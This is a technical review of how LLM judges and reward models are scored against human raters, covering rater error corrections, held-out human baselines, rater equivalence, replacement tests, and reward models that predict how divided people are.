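If raters are wrong 20% of the time and the model agrees with them 70% of the time, its true accuracy is (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 83%.

The estimated accuracy depends heavily on the assumed error rate. The same 70% agreement implies an accuracy of 79% if raters are wrong 15% of the time, 90% if they are wrong 25% of the time, and 100% if they are wrong 30% of the time.

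It matters even more whether the classifier's errors are independent of the raters' errors. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which raters are right on 90% of items. A perfect classifier would agree with them 90% of the time, but so would a classifier with 80% accuracy that repeats all their mistakes and makes as many of its own. In the example with 20% rater error and 70% agreement, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 90% if the errors can overlap in any way. Lam and Stork also derive bounds for errors that aren't independent. Resnick and colleagues consider it generally unsafe to assume independence, because models may pick up on different features of an item than people do.

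When disagreement is real, the corrected score measures how often the model sides with the majority, which is probably not what the tester wanted to know. Suppose people split 80–20 on every item and nobody makes a mistake. The correction still treats the 20% as mistaken, so a model that agrees with 70% of ratings gets a corrected score of 83%. It does side with the majority on 83% of items, but the average share of people who agree with it is still 70%.

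If some items are more divided than others, the corrected score can also misstate how often a model sides with the majority. Across the 100 items in the first example, the minority averages 27.5%. If a tester uses this as the raters' error rate, model Y gets a corrected score of 80%, which matches how often it sides with the majority. Model X gets 93%, although it sides with the majority only 70% of the time. The correction fails for X because all its misses are on divided items and so aren't independent of the raters' dissent. Real models probably resemble X more than Y, since Nie and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both found that models do worst on the items that divide people. The correction would then overstate how often they side with the majority.

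It is better to use the formula to correct only for slips, where people misreport their own view. If repeat ratings show that this happens 10% of the time, 70% observed agreement becomes (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 75% agreement with people's settled views. The correction still requires slips to be independent of the model's verdicts, but it no longer treats a dissenting opinion as a mistake.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) develop a fuller version of this idea. They define a rater's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they rated an item many times. They estimate how often ratings differ from the primary label using questions that the same people answered more than once, or approximate it from the pattern of ratings when a dataset has no repeats. They then estimate how primary labels are distributed on each item and score the model's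 decision against each rater's primary label.

On a well-known test of toxic comment detection, models had reportedly reached a ROC AUC of 0.95, the chance that a classifier ranks a toxic comment above a non-toxic one. After the adjustment, even a hypothetical classifier that predicted every pooled label perfectly would score only 0.73. The adjustment changed little for object recognition. One advantage of the method is that the tester doesn't have to decide in advance whether a task is objective. But it counts a rater's consistent misreading of the instructions as an opinion, because that rater also has a stable primary label.

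### When the reference is an average score

With numerical ratings and squared error, pooling the ratings into a mean leaves the gap between two models unchanged, but it makes every model look better. For a model's score f and an item whose ratings have the mean z̄,

average of (f − z)² over raters = (f − z̄)² + variance of the ratings

Scoring against the mean removes the variance term.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the improvement can be. Ten LLM judges scored 2,000 responses, each on a different quality such as truthfulness or clarity, and the researchers trained a small model to predict a rater's score from the ten judges' scores. The raters were simulated by language models playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive.

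The combined judges explained 57.5% of the variance when the target for each response was the score of one randomly chosen character, and 69.5% when it was the mean score of all 14 characters. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences limited their results more than the method of combining judges did.

The increase doesn't mean that the system serves anyone better with the second target. If its predictions were equally good in both cases, the formula above implies that differences between characters account for about 17% of the variance in individual scores (1 − 0.575/0.695), and averaging removes this variance. Training on the less noisy mean may also have improved the predictions somewhat.

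The system predicted some characters' scores much better than others'. When the researchers trained a separate version for each character, it explained 69.3% of the variance in the student's scores and 44.2% in the child's. A developer who reported only the result for the mean would miss this difference. Sprejer and colleagues suggest that some characters may have rated more consistently than others. Since all the raters were simulated, the study illustrates the effect of averaging but can't show how much real people would differ.

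### How often the choice changes a ranking

A ranking of models can stay the same even when many of the labels change. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two groups of raters in MultiPref, where two experts and two crowd workers judged each pair of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time, but the six chatbots that wrote the responses ranked in the same order under both sets of labels. This compares two groups of raters, not majorities with individuals, but it gives some idea of how much the labels can change without changing a ranking.

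The ranking stayed the same partly because switching groups moved a chatbot's win rate by about two points, and most adjacent chatbots were more than two points apart. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least two of six chatbots would swap places, rising to 86% for ten chatbots spread over the same range. The 86% figure is extrapolated from only six chatbots, but reward models on public leaderboards are often less than a point apart, so the choice of reference could easily reorder them.

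Majority labels also need a rule for ties. The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on half of the pairs, so the rule determined the expert label on those. Depending on the rule, experts and crowd workers picked opposite winners on between 2.5% and 29.8% of all 10,461 pairs. One hypothetical rule, which put response A ahead of a tie and a tie ahead of response B, changed the rank of four of the six chatbots. A tester who scores against each rater separately doesn't need a tie-breaking rule to combine their votes.

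Close votes cause a similar problem. *STABLEVAL* (2026) argues that if even one majority label is decided by a single vote, a ranking based on majority labels can change with a different sample of raters. The systems' scores also have to be close for this to happen. If one rater in the majority of a 2–1 vote switches sides, a model's result on that item reverses under majority scoring but moves by only a third when the model is scored against individual raters.

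A tester who has kept the individual ratings can compute both scores from them. If the two scores favour different models, it helps to report results separately for clear and divided items. Suppose model X matches the majority on 100% of clear items and 40% of divided ones, while model Y matches it on 80% of each. A developer who wants to filter out responses that nearly everyone dislikes should choose X. A developer who has good reason to think that the divided items have right answers, and that the majority usually finds them, should choose Y.

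## When does a judge match human raters, and when does it only appear to?

A judge's score means little until testers compare it with the score of a person who takes the same test. In the earlier example of models X and Y, raters split 90–10 on half the items and 55–45 on the other half. Model X matches the majority on 70% of the items, while a person picked at random matches it on 72.5%. A tester who instead compares X's 70% with the 66% rate at which two random people agree with each other will wrongly conclude that X outperforms people.

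X scores higher than a person when both are scored against individual raters (69.5% vs. 66%). Using individual raters or a panel as the reference is fair, as long as the model and the person are scored against the same one. The common error is to score the model against a panel and people against each other.

### Why it is easier to agree with a panel

Averaging several ratings removes part of the raters' random deviations, so anyone's scores correlate more strongly with a panel's mean than with one member's ratings. If two raters correlate at r, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the mean of K ratings a reliability of R, one further rater correlates with that mean at √(r × R). For r = 0.3, this gives:

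| Raters in the panel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One further rater's correlation with their mean | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

A judge exactly as good as one person would therefore correlate at 0.45 with the mean of five raters, and would seem clearly better than a person when compared with the 0.30 correlation between pairs of people.

A held-out human baseline avoids this error. The tester sets one rater aside, pools the others' ratings, measures how well that rater agrees with the pooled label, and repeats this for every rater. Leaving the rater out of the pool is essential. If three raters correlate with one another at 0.3 and the tester compares each of them with the mean of all three, each rater's own rating raises the correlation to 0.73. A judge that also correlates at 0.3 with each rater would reach only 0.41 against the same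 mean, so it would look much worse than a human rater when it is just as good.

The held-out baseline still favours the judge slightly, because the judge is compared with all K raters and the held-out person with only K − 1. With r = 0.3 and three raters, the judge scores 0.41 and the person 0.37. With nine raters, the scores are 0.49 and 0.48. Testers can remove the advantage by scoring the judge against the same smaller panels.

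### Judges of software against a held-out person

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this baseline to three software-engineering benchmarks. The first has 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, each rated by three people. The second has 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. Six volunteers rated how well each message explained what had changed and why. The third has 124 Java snippets that nine students rated for readability. For each benchmark, the researchers used the judge that had done best in the original study: GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

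The pooled label is the median rating, and the measure is Krippendorff's alpha for ordered categories.

| Benchmark and criterion | People with each other | Judge with the panel | Held-out person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content adequacy | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Python summaries: content adequacy | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
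| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The judge agrees with the panel better than people agree with each other on readability and on explaining why the code changed, but it doesn't beat the held-out person on any criterion.

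The original study of commit messages made the uneven comparison. According to He and colleagues, its researchers found that GPT-4's correlation with the mean of six raters was close to the correlations between pairs of raters, and took this as evidence that GPT-4 performed comparably to the raters. That conclusion holds up fairly well for "why", where GPT-4's correlation is 0.75 against a held-out baseline of 0.78, but not for "what", where it is 0.41 against 0.65.

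With only 124 snippets, the readability gap between 0.28 and 0.40 could be chance. He and colleagues also compared the judges with one rater at a time. Mistral Large's alpha with individual students averaged 0.11, while the students' alpha with each other averaged 0.18. That gap could also be chance, but on the other eight criteria the human raters' lead was statistically significant.

### Why contested items flatter the judge

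In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) recommended grouping items by how much the human raters agreed and reporting a judge's agreement with those raters for each group. They also found that on disputed items, an automatic rater can agree with the majority label more closely than people agree with each other.

He and colleagues built on this by adding the held-out person to each group. They counted a summary as contested if its three raters all gave different scores, and a commit message if its ratings spanned two points or more. Contested items made up 3–12% of the summaries, depending on the language and criterion, and 45–50% of the commit messages.

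GPT-4-turbo seems to do well on the contested summaries. For content adequacy, its alpha with the panel is 0.45 on 23 Java summaries and 0.41 on 68 Python ones, while the held-out person's is about 0. Both differences are statistically significant, even though the judge and the person are compared with similar references.

The leads can come from the way the researchers chose the items. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are equally good raters, every item has two options, and a tester picks out the items on which Ana and Ben disagree. On those items, Ana and Ben agree 0% of the time. Cleo always matches one of them, so she agrees with a randomly picked one 50% of the time. She looks much better than the other two only because the tester didn't use her ratings to choose the items. An LLM judge has the same advantage when researchers choose items on which the human raters disagree.

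He and colleagues checked this by putting one of the three human raters in the judge's place and letting the other two determine which summaries were contested. The human judge led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same items and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30, so its lead is not evidence that it judges contested summaries better than a person.

On contested commit messages rated for "why", GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the panel, against 0.40 between people. The held-out person reached 0.57, which reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.06. There were enough raters to use three to choose the contested messages and the other three as the baseline, and this split reduced the lead to 0.03. Neither of these smaller leads is good evidence that GPT-4 judges better. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when compared with one rater at a time, but those messages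 were chosen because the same raters disagreed on them.

Selecting items with high agreement has the opposite effect. If a tester picks items on which all raters gave the same score, human agreement is 1 by definition, and a judge that differs from them anywhere will look worse. In the study by He and colleagues, judges fell well short of people on such items, and part of that shortfall comes from the selection. When they let the other five raters pick the unanimous commit messages, the held-out person's alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", though GPT-4 was still significantly behind. On the readability snippets with the most agreement, a similar check reduced Mistral Large's shortfall from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant. The comparisons over all items avoid this problem, so they are the study's best evidence.

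### Do newer models close the gap?

He and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same benchmarks. All three scored significantly below the held-out person on all nine criteria. On readability they scored 0.17 to 0.19, compared with the person's 0.40, and on "why" they scored 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.78. Each newer model beat the original study's judge on at most four of the nine criteria.

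CodeVisionary and SE-Jury each combine several verdicts from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. On readability, they scored 0.52 and 0.46, neither significantly different from the held-out person's score. When He and colleagues used the same eight-student panels for the judge and the person, CodeVisionary scored significantly higher than the person. But SE-Jury's alpha for the conciseness of Python summaries was −0.24, which is worse than chance.

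The lack of progress probably reflects the set-up as well as the models. The researchers reused the prompts that had worked best with the older judges. Those judges had also scored best of several candidates on the same items, so their results may have been partly luck. Alpha also falls when a judge ranks items correctly but scores them all a point too low. GPT-5.5's alpha of −0.01 for the conciseness of Java summaries may mean that it used the scale differently from the human raters or applied a different standard of conciseness. A few rated examples in the prompt might help with either problem.

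He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which gives contested items less weight. For each item, C is the average distance between two raters' scores, and D is the average distance between the judge's score and the raters'. D₀ is the same distance for a scorer who draws at random from all the ratings in the benchmark. The item's weight w is D₀ − C, or 0 if that is negative, and

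HCA = Σ w(D₀ − D) / Σ w(D₀ − C)

A random scorer gets an HCA of about 0, and an HCA of 1 represents the agreement among people. In the paper's example, the raters give one item 5, 5 and 5 and another 4, 4 and 3. The judge gives both items a 4. If all five possible scores are equally common in the benchmark, D₀ is 2 for the first item and 1.33 for the second, and the judge's HCA is 0.60. On the real commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.87 for "why" and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 for "what".

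A judge that scores below 1 may still be as good as a person. The weights favour items on which these raters happened to agree, which makes the human reference look better than it is. For example, suppose that every item has two options and splits the population 80–20, that three people rate each item, and that both options are equally common overall. A fourth person from the same population would then have an HCA of only about 0.58.

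### Rater equivalence

Resnick and colleagues express a judge's score as the number of human raters whose combined verdict would score the same. The tester draws k ratings of each item, combines them into one verdict, and scores it as the judge is scored, against raters outside the group. Repeating this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a curve that normally rises with k. The judge's rater equivalence is the value of k at which the curve reaches the judge's score. In one illustration it is 1.96, because the judge does better than one rater and slightly worse than two.

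If the score is a correlation and raters deviate independently, the curve has a simple form. A judge that correlates at c with the population's average rating is worth

c²(1 − r) / [r(1 − c²)]

raters, where r is the correlation between two people. With r = 0.3, a judge at 0.55 is worth one rater and a judge at 0.75 is worth three.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure to GPT-5 as a judge of advertising. Thirty-six people in China rated how well ten types of advertisement would fit at 31 places in seven chatbot responses. GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the mean human rating. When the researchers compared each participant with the mean of the others, GPT-5 did better than 29 of the 36, but its rater equivalence was only about two. Both results can hold because one person's ratings are noisy, and averaging even two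 people's ratings reduces the noise a lot. By the formula, a rater equivalence of two at this correlation implies that two participants' ratings correlated at about 0.28, and that the mean of ten participants' ratings would correlate at about 0.89 with the population's average.

Averaging several LLM judges brought only modest gains, so a developer can't assume that ten judges would do as well as twenty human raters. The result also comes from only seven responses and a group of highly educated raters.

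Rater equivalence depends on combining the human ratings well. When there are two options, a majority vote of two people, with ties settled by coin toss, is no more accurate than one person's vote. A judge slightly better than one person would then appear to be worth more than two. Resnick and colleagues prefer to calculate the probability of each possible next rating from the k ratings, and they prove that this method is optimal when the score is cross-entropy.

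### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a yes-or-no test for whether a developer should replace human raters with the judge, a question rater equivalence doesn't settle. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

The tester holds out one rater and, on each item that person rated, measures how closely the judge and the held-out person each match the remaining raters. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label. For scores, it is based on the squared distance from their ratings. Let ρ(judge) be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and ρ(person) the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The hypotheses are

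H₀: ρ(judge) ≤ ρ(person) − ε
H₁: ρ(judge) > ρ(person) − ε

The cost parameter ε is how far the judge may fall behind a human rater and still be worth using because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The tester runs a t-test for each rater and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters in these tests.

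Suppose three people rate 100 items, and we compare the judge with each person to see which is closer to the other two people's ratings. In each comparison, the judge is closer on 20 items, the person is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so ρ(judge) is 0.75 and ρ(person) is 0.80. With ε = 0.2, the p-value is about 0.01 in each comparison, and the judge passes, even though each person is closer more often. With ε = 0.1, the p-value is about 0.23, and the judge fails. The same ratings could therefore justify replacing experts, for whom ε is 0.2, but not crowd workers, for whom it is 0.1.

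Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. They rank judges by averaging ρ(judge) over the raters, but this average can make a judge look better than it is because ties count in the judge's favor. When GPT-4o compared chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, it was at least as close as a randomly chosen expert 77% of the time, but it didn't beat any of the three experts in the test.

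With numerical scores, a judge can also pass the test by giving every response the average score. If people's ratings are normally distributed and correlate at 0.3, such a judge will be closer than a held-out person to five other raters on about 60% of items. With enough items, it would pass even with ε = 0, although it can't tell a good response from a bad one. Something similar may have happened with SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries. Mistral-7B's scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.12, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o, but Mistral-7B had the higher average ρ (0.62 against 0.48). Calderon and colleagues attribute the anomaly partly to some scores being much more common than others, and offer a correction for that.

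The successor to this procedure, *AltRA-Test*, would catch the constant judge. It draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls. The tester repeats this on resampled items. By default, a judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%, with 95% confidence. The tester doesn't need to know who gave which rating, so the test works even when each person rated only a few items.

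Across 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. One dataset, of labelled photographs, has known correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on that dataset, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing means little when the human raters hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the raters' alpha fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend a minimum of 0.2. MultiPref meets this minimum with an alpha of 0.28, but most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs do not.

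### Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* compares a judge with the normal variation between people. Three experts each compared 1,994 answers with correct answers supplied by the researchers and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then tested 54 LLM judges in two steps.

The first step requires a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' mean score, a fixed threshold that isn't based on human performance. Thirty-six judges passed. If the experts correlate with each other at about 0.8, as their agreement suggests, a fourth expert would correlate at about 0.86 with the mean of the other three, and only ten judges reached that level.

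The second step averages the judge's kappa with each of the three experts and compares it with the experts' kappas with each other, which average 0.801:

z = (judge's average kappa − average kappa between people) / (standard deviation of the kappas between people)

The 23 judges with z between −1 and 1 count as "human-like". Another four had z above 1 and count as "super-consistent", because they agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. The paper accepts both groups, but cautions that super-consistency might mean a judge is more reliable or might mean it oversimplifies. Nine judges passed the first step but failed the second.

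Comparing the judge with individual experts avoids the panel error, but the standard deviation is a weak point because it comes from only three pairs of people. If those pairs happened to agree almost equally well, the standard deviation would be tiny, and a trivial shortfall would count as a failure. Recruiting more experts would fix this, but collecting more items wouldn't.

The published z-scores also don't fit the human average of 0.801. One Qwen3 model has a kappa of 0.780 and a z-score of −0.04, which implies a human average of about 0.78. Eleven judges have a z-score above 0, but only five have a kappa above 0.801. According to the paper, the human average varies with the judge in the group, but the paper's formula uses only the kappas between people.

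### How one judge can pass and fail

Suppose six people score each of 300 responses, and the scores of any two people correlate at 0.3. One judge is slightly worse than a person, because its scores vary as much as theirs do but correlate with each person's at 0.27. Another judge gives every response the average score. The table shows the results each judge would get on average, assuming normally distributed ratings.

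| Test | Slightly worse than a person | Always gives the average |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the mean of five raters, compared with 0.30 between people | 0.41, seems to win | Undefined |
| The same correlation, compared with 0.45 for a held-out person | 0.41, falls short | Undefined |
| Rater equivalence | 0.75 raters | 0 raters |
| Alternative annotator test, ε = 0.2 | Closer on 49% of items, passes | Closer on 60% of items, passes |
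| *AltRA-Test* | Alpha falls from 0.30 to 0.28, more likely to fail than pass | Alpha falls from 0.30 to 0.15, fails |

The slightly worse judge is worth only 0.75 of a human rater, but both replacement tests allow a small loss because the judge is cheap. In *AltRA-Test*, its true loss of 0.02 is within the permitted 0.07 (10% of 0.70), but with 300 items the estimate is usually too uncertain to give the required 95% confidence. With 1,000 items, the judge would probably pass. Whether it is good enough to use depends on what ratings the developer would otherwise pay for.

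A judge can also do well or badly on the same items depending on what the tester counts. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had three LLMs pick the acceptable sentence in each of 348 English pairs that about 20 people had judged. The LLMs agreed with the majority of held-out people on 94% to 95% of pairs, compared with 87% for one person and 93% for a panel of five.

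But the purpose of the exercise was to find pairs that the benchmark's creators had labelled wrongly. On 19 pairs, no more than half of the people chose the sentence that the creators had marked as acceptable. A single person caught 47% of these pairs on average, and the LLMs caught between 9% and 20%. These rates are rough because there were only 19 pairs. High agreement can still go together with poor detection, since a judge that approved every label would agree with the majority on about 95% of all pairs without catching any of the 19.

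## Can the spread of ratings serve as the reference?

A judge that always picks the majority label gets the best possible score against pooled labels and against individual raters, even if it can't tell which items people disagree on. Plank argues that testers should therefore also compare a model's output with the distribution of human labels. Plank also criticizes papers that train models on disagreement but test them only on majority labels.

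The choice of reference can change which model looks better. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) uses the items that Nie and colleagues had 100 people re-rate. Kohli trained one language model on the majority labels and another on soft labels, and repeated this five times.

| Measure | Trained on majority labels | Trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|
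| Accuracy against the majority | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| Calibration error against the majority | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| KL divergence from the human shares | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| Correlation with human entropy | 0.49 | 0.64 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often its choice matches the majority. It penalizes a model for giving 62% to an option that 62% of people chose, because choosing that option matches the majority 100% of the time. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly between two options. The last row therefore measures whether the model is less certain on items people disagree on.

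*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees et al., 2026) compared 11 systems that grade the severity of cyberbullying. Systems with similar accuracy against the majority vote of five raters differed greatly in how well they matched the distribution of the raters' votes. On three datasets, adjusting an existing model's probabilities after training gave most of the benefit of training on distributions.

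Temperature scaling, a common adjustment, divides all of a model's scores by the same number. If the number is 2, a score gap of 2 shrinks to 1, and the probability of the higher-scoring option falls from 88% to 73%. This can correct general overconfidence but can't help a model identify which items are divisive. Kohli found a similar limit with label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of every training label to the other options. At its best setting, label smoothing closed over half of the gap in KL divergence, but no setting raised the correlation with human entropy above 0.49.

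### What a reward model has to output

Testers can compare a reward model with a 70–30 split by converting its scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can also use this formula to train on soft labels. If three of four raters prefer response A, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a 75% chance, which requires a score gap of 1.1.

Another option is to predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response's reward. If the rewards of A and B are independent and normally distributed,

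P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A developer can also train several reward functions and count the share that score A above B. This can represent preferences that one set of scores can't. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits this, but three reward functions fit it exactly.

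### Why 50% is ambiguous

A reward model can give each of two poems a 50% chance of being preferred in three different situations. Half the public may prefer one poem and half the other. People may find the poems equally good and choose arbitrarily. Or nearly everyone may prefer the first poem, and the model may be bad at judging poetry.

Predicting a variance doesn't necessarily resolve this. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that pairwise preferences alone can't determine the means and variances. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. For example, a gap of 1 between two means with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives the same 84% probability as a gap of 2 with a combined standard deviation of 2.

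Their solution is to add labels for whether each response exceeds two quality thresholds. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding a threshold of 1, its quality must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. In their experiments, however, the labels came from a single score by another reward model or an LLM judge, so although they improved accuracy, they contain no information about how much people disagree.

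A developer can look for model uncertainty by training several copies of the model on different samples of the data. If all the copies give a pair about 50%, people are probably divided or indifferent. If they range from 10% to 90%, the range reflects model uncertainty. Collecting more ratings for some of these pairs would test either conclusion.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models are less decisive when people disagree. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either one majority label per pair or every rater's label as a separate example, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The table gives the average probability that the MultiPref models assigned to the response they themselves preferred, which measures how decisive they were regardless of whether they were right.

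| Human ratings of the pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Both models were about as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones. Training on all the labels made the model less decisive on both kinds. An average of 0.66 is reasonable for divided pairs, since a 3–1 vote corresponds to 0.75 and a 2–2 vote to 0.50. But 0.67 is too low for pairs the raters agreed on.

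Both models were less decisive on ties, probably because similar responses get similar scores. But a long answer and a short one can get very different scores even if people disagree about which is better. An LLM judge behaved much the same way on MultiPref, naming a winner on 73% of agreed pairs, 74% of divided pairs and 43% of ties. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's pooled helpfulness scores showed a weaker pattern, with an average score gap of 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on divided pairs and 0.86 on ties.

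Zhang and colleagues then trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward. They counted a difference between two rewards of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one. Training matched the predicted probability of each outcome to the share of raters who chose it. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier to predict the share of raters who would give a response each score from 1 to 5.

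AUROC measures how well each model detects divided pairs. It is the chance that a divided pair gets a higher divisiveness score than an agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, a smaller gap between the two responses' scores counted as a sign of division. Accuracy in the table measures agreement with individual raters.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
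|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Score classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset with little or no loss of accuracy. On MultiPref, part of the gain comes from the ordinary models scoring below chance. Treating a larger score gap as a sign that raters are divided would turn an AUROC of 0.438 into 0.562, only about 0.05 below the distributional model. The distributional model's AUROC of 0.615 is also too low for a developer to use it to discard pairs automatically.

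The predictions can still help people find items to review. Zhang and colleagues used the score classifier to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, and read the 50 it ranked most divisive. For 21 of these prompts, some models complied with a request that others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Eight more prompts were underspecified.

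The mean-and-variance model can't represent the ratings of a response that some people love and others hate, because a normal distribution has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with a model that turns random noise into a possible reward, step by step, and repeats this to build up a distribution. The paper compares this model with a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every HelpSteer2 response. For helpfulness, the summed absolute difference between the predicted and human shares of each rating was 0.91 for the model and 1.01 for the baseline. For correctness, the model did slightly worse than the baseline, at 1.01 against 0.99.

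### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose matching human disagreement with a set of reward functions. Each function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. For a prompt x and responses A and B, the set's predicted share is the total weight of the functions that prefer A:

p̂ = Σ α_j × 1[r_j(x, A) > r_j(x, B)]

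The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If p* is the true share of people who prefer A, the set is ε-pairwise calibrated when the average of (p̂ − p*)² over prompts and pairs of responses is at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the typical error is about ten percentage points.

Their main theoretical result is that about 1/ε reward functions are enough, however many people there are. To see why, suppose a developer draws k people at random and gives each a reward function that reproduces that person's preferences. The squared error of the resulting share would average p*(1 − p*)/k, or at most 1/(4k). Some set of k people must do at least as well as the average, so 25 functions are enough for ε = 0.01.

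The theorem doesn't show how to find those functions, because developers don't observe anyone's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known shares. In practice, they train one reward model on the soft labels, train the next on the remaining errors, and adjust the weights after each addition.

They also prove that developers can remove extreme reward functions with a limited loss of calibration. This guarantee is weak when people are very divided. On MultiPref, the majority averages 63% of ratings, so even the best reward function disagrees with at least 37%. Under the theorem, an outlier must disagree at least twice as often as the best function, which here means at least 74% of the time, and the limit on the loss is useful only with a stricter definition.

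Halpern and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, whose ratings come from models. Sets of two to four reward models had a lower squared error than the best possible single reward function that always picks one response. But that standard is easy to beat when people are divided. If the majority's share is p, always picking the majority's choice gives an error of (1 − p)², while predicting 50–50 gives (p − 0.5)², which is lower by 0.75 − p. On MultiPref, predicting 50–50 for every pair would therefore beat the best single function by 0.12, and a developer could make that prediction with two reward functions that always disagree.

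The results are more convincing for the Reddit summaries, where the majority averages 84% and predicting 50–50 would do worse by 0.09. A single Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels would be a better comparison throughout, because it can also output intermediate probabilities.

A calibrated set also doesn't identify real groups of people. If half of raters prefer short answers and half prefer formal ones, separate comparisons of length and tone don't reveal whether these are the same people. Halpern and colleagues aim only to reproduce the shares. (Finding out which raters hold which views requires information about the raters themselves.)

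### Do LLM judges reproduce human spread?

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested six models that process both video and text on 300 TikTok posts. The people who answered five questions about each post largely agreed on whether it was political or concerned the state election in Saxony, but often disagreed on whether it was intolerant, meant to entertain, or meant to provoke reflection. On the two questions where people largely agreed, the largest Qwen model outperformed the smaller ones, while the medium and large Gemma models were nearly equal.

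For the disputed questions, the researchers ran each model five times and scored it by the squared difference between its share of "yes" answers and the human share, so lower scores are better.

| Question | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerant | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Entertaining | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
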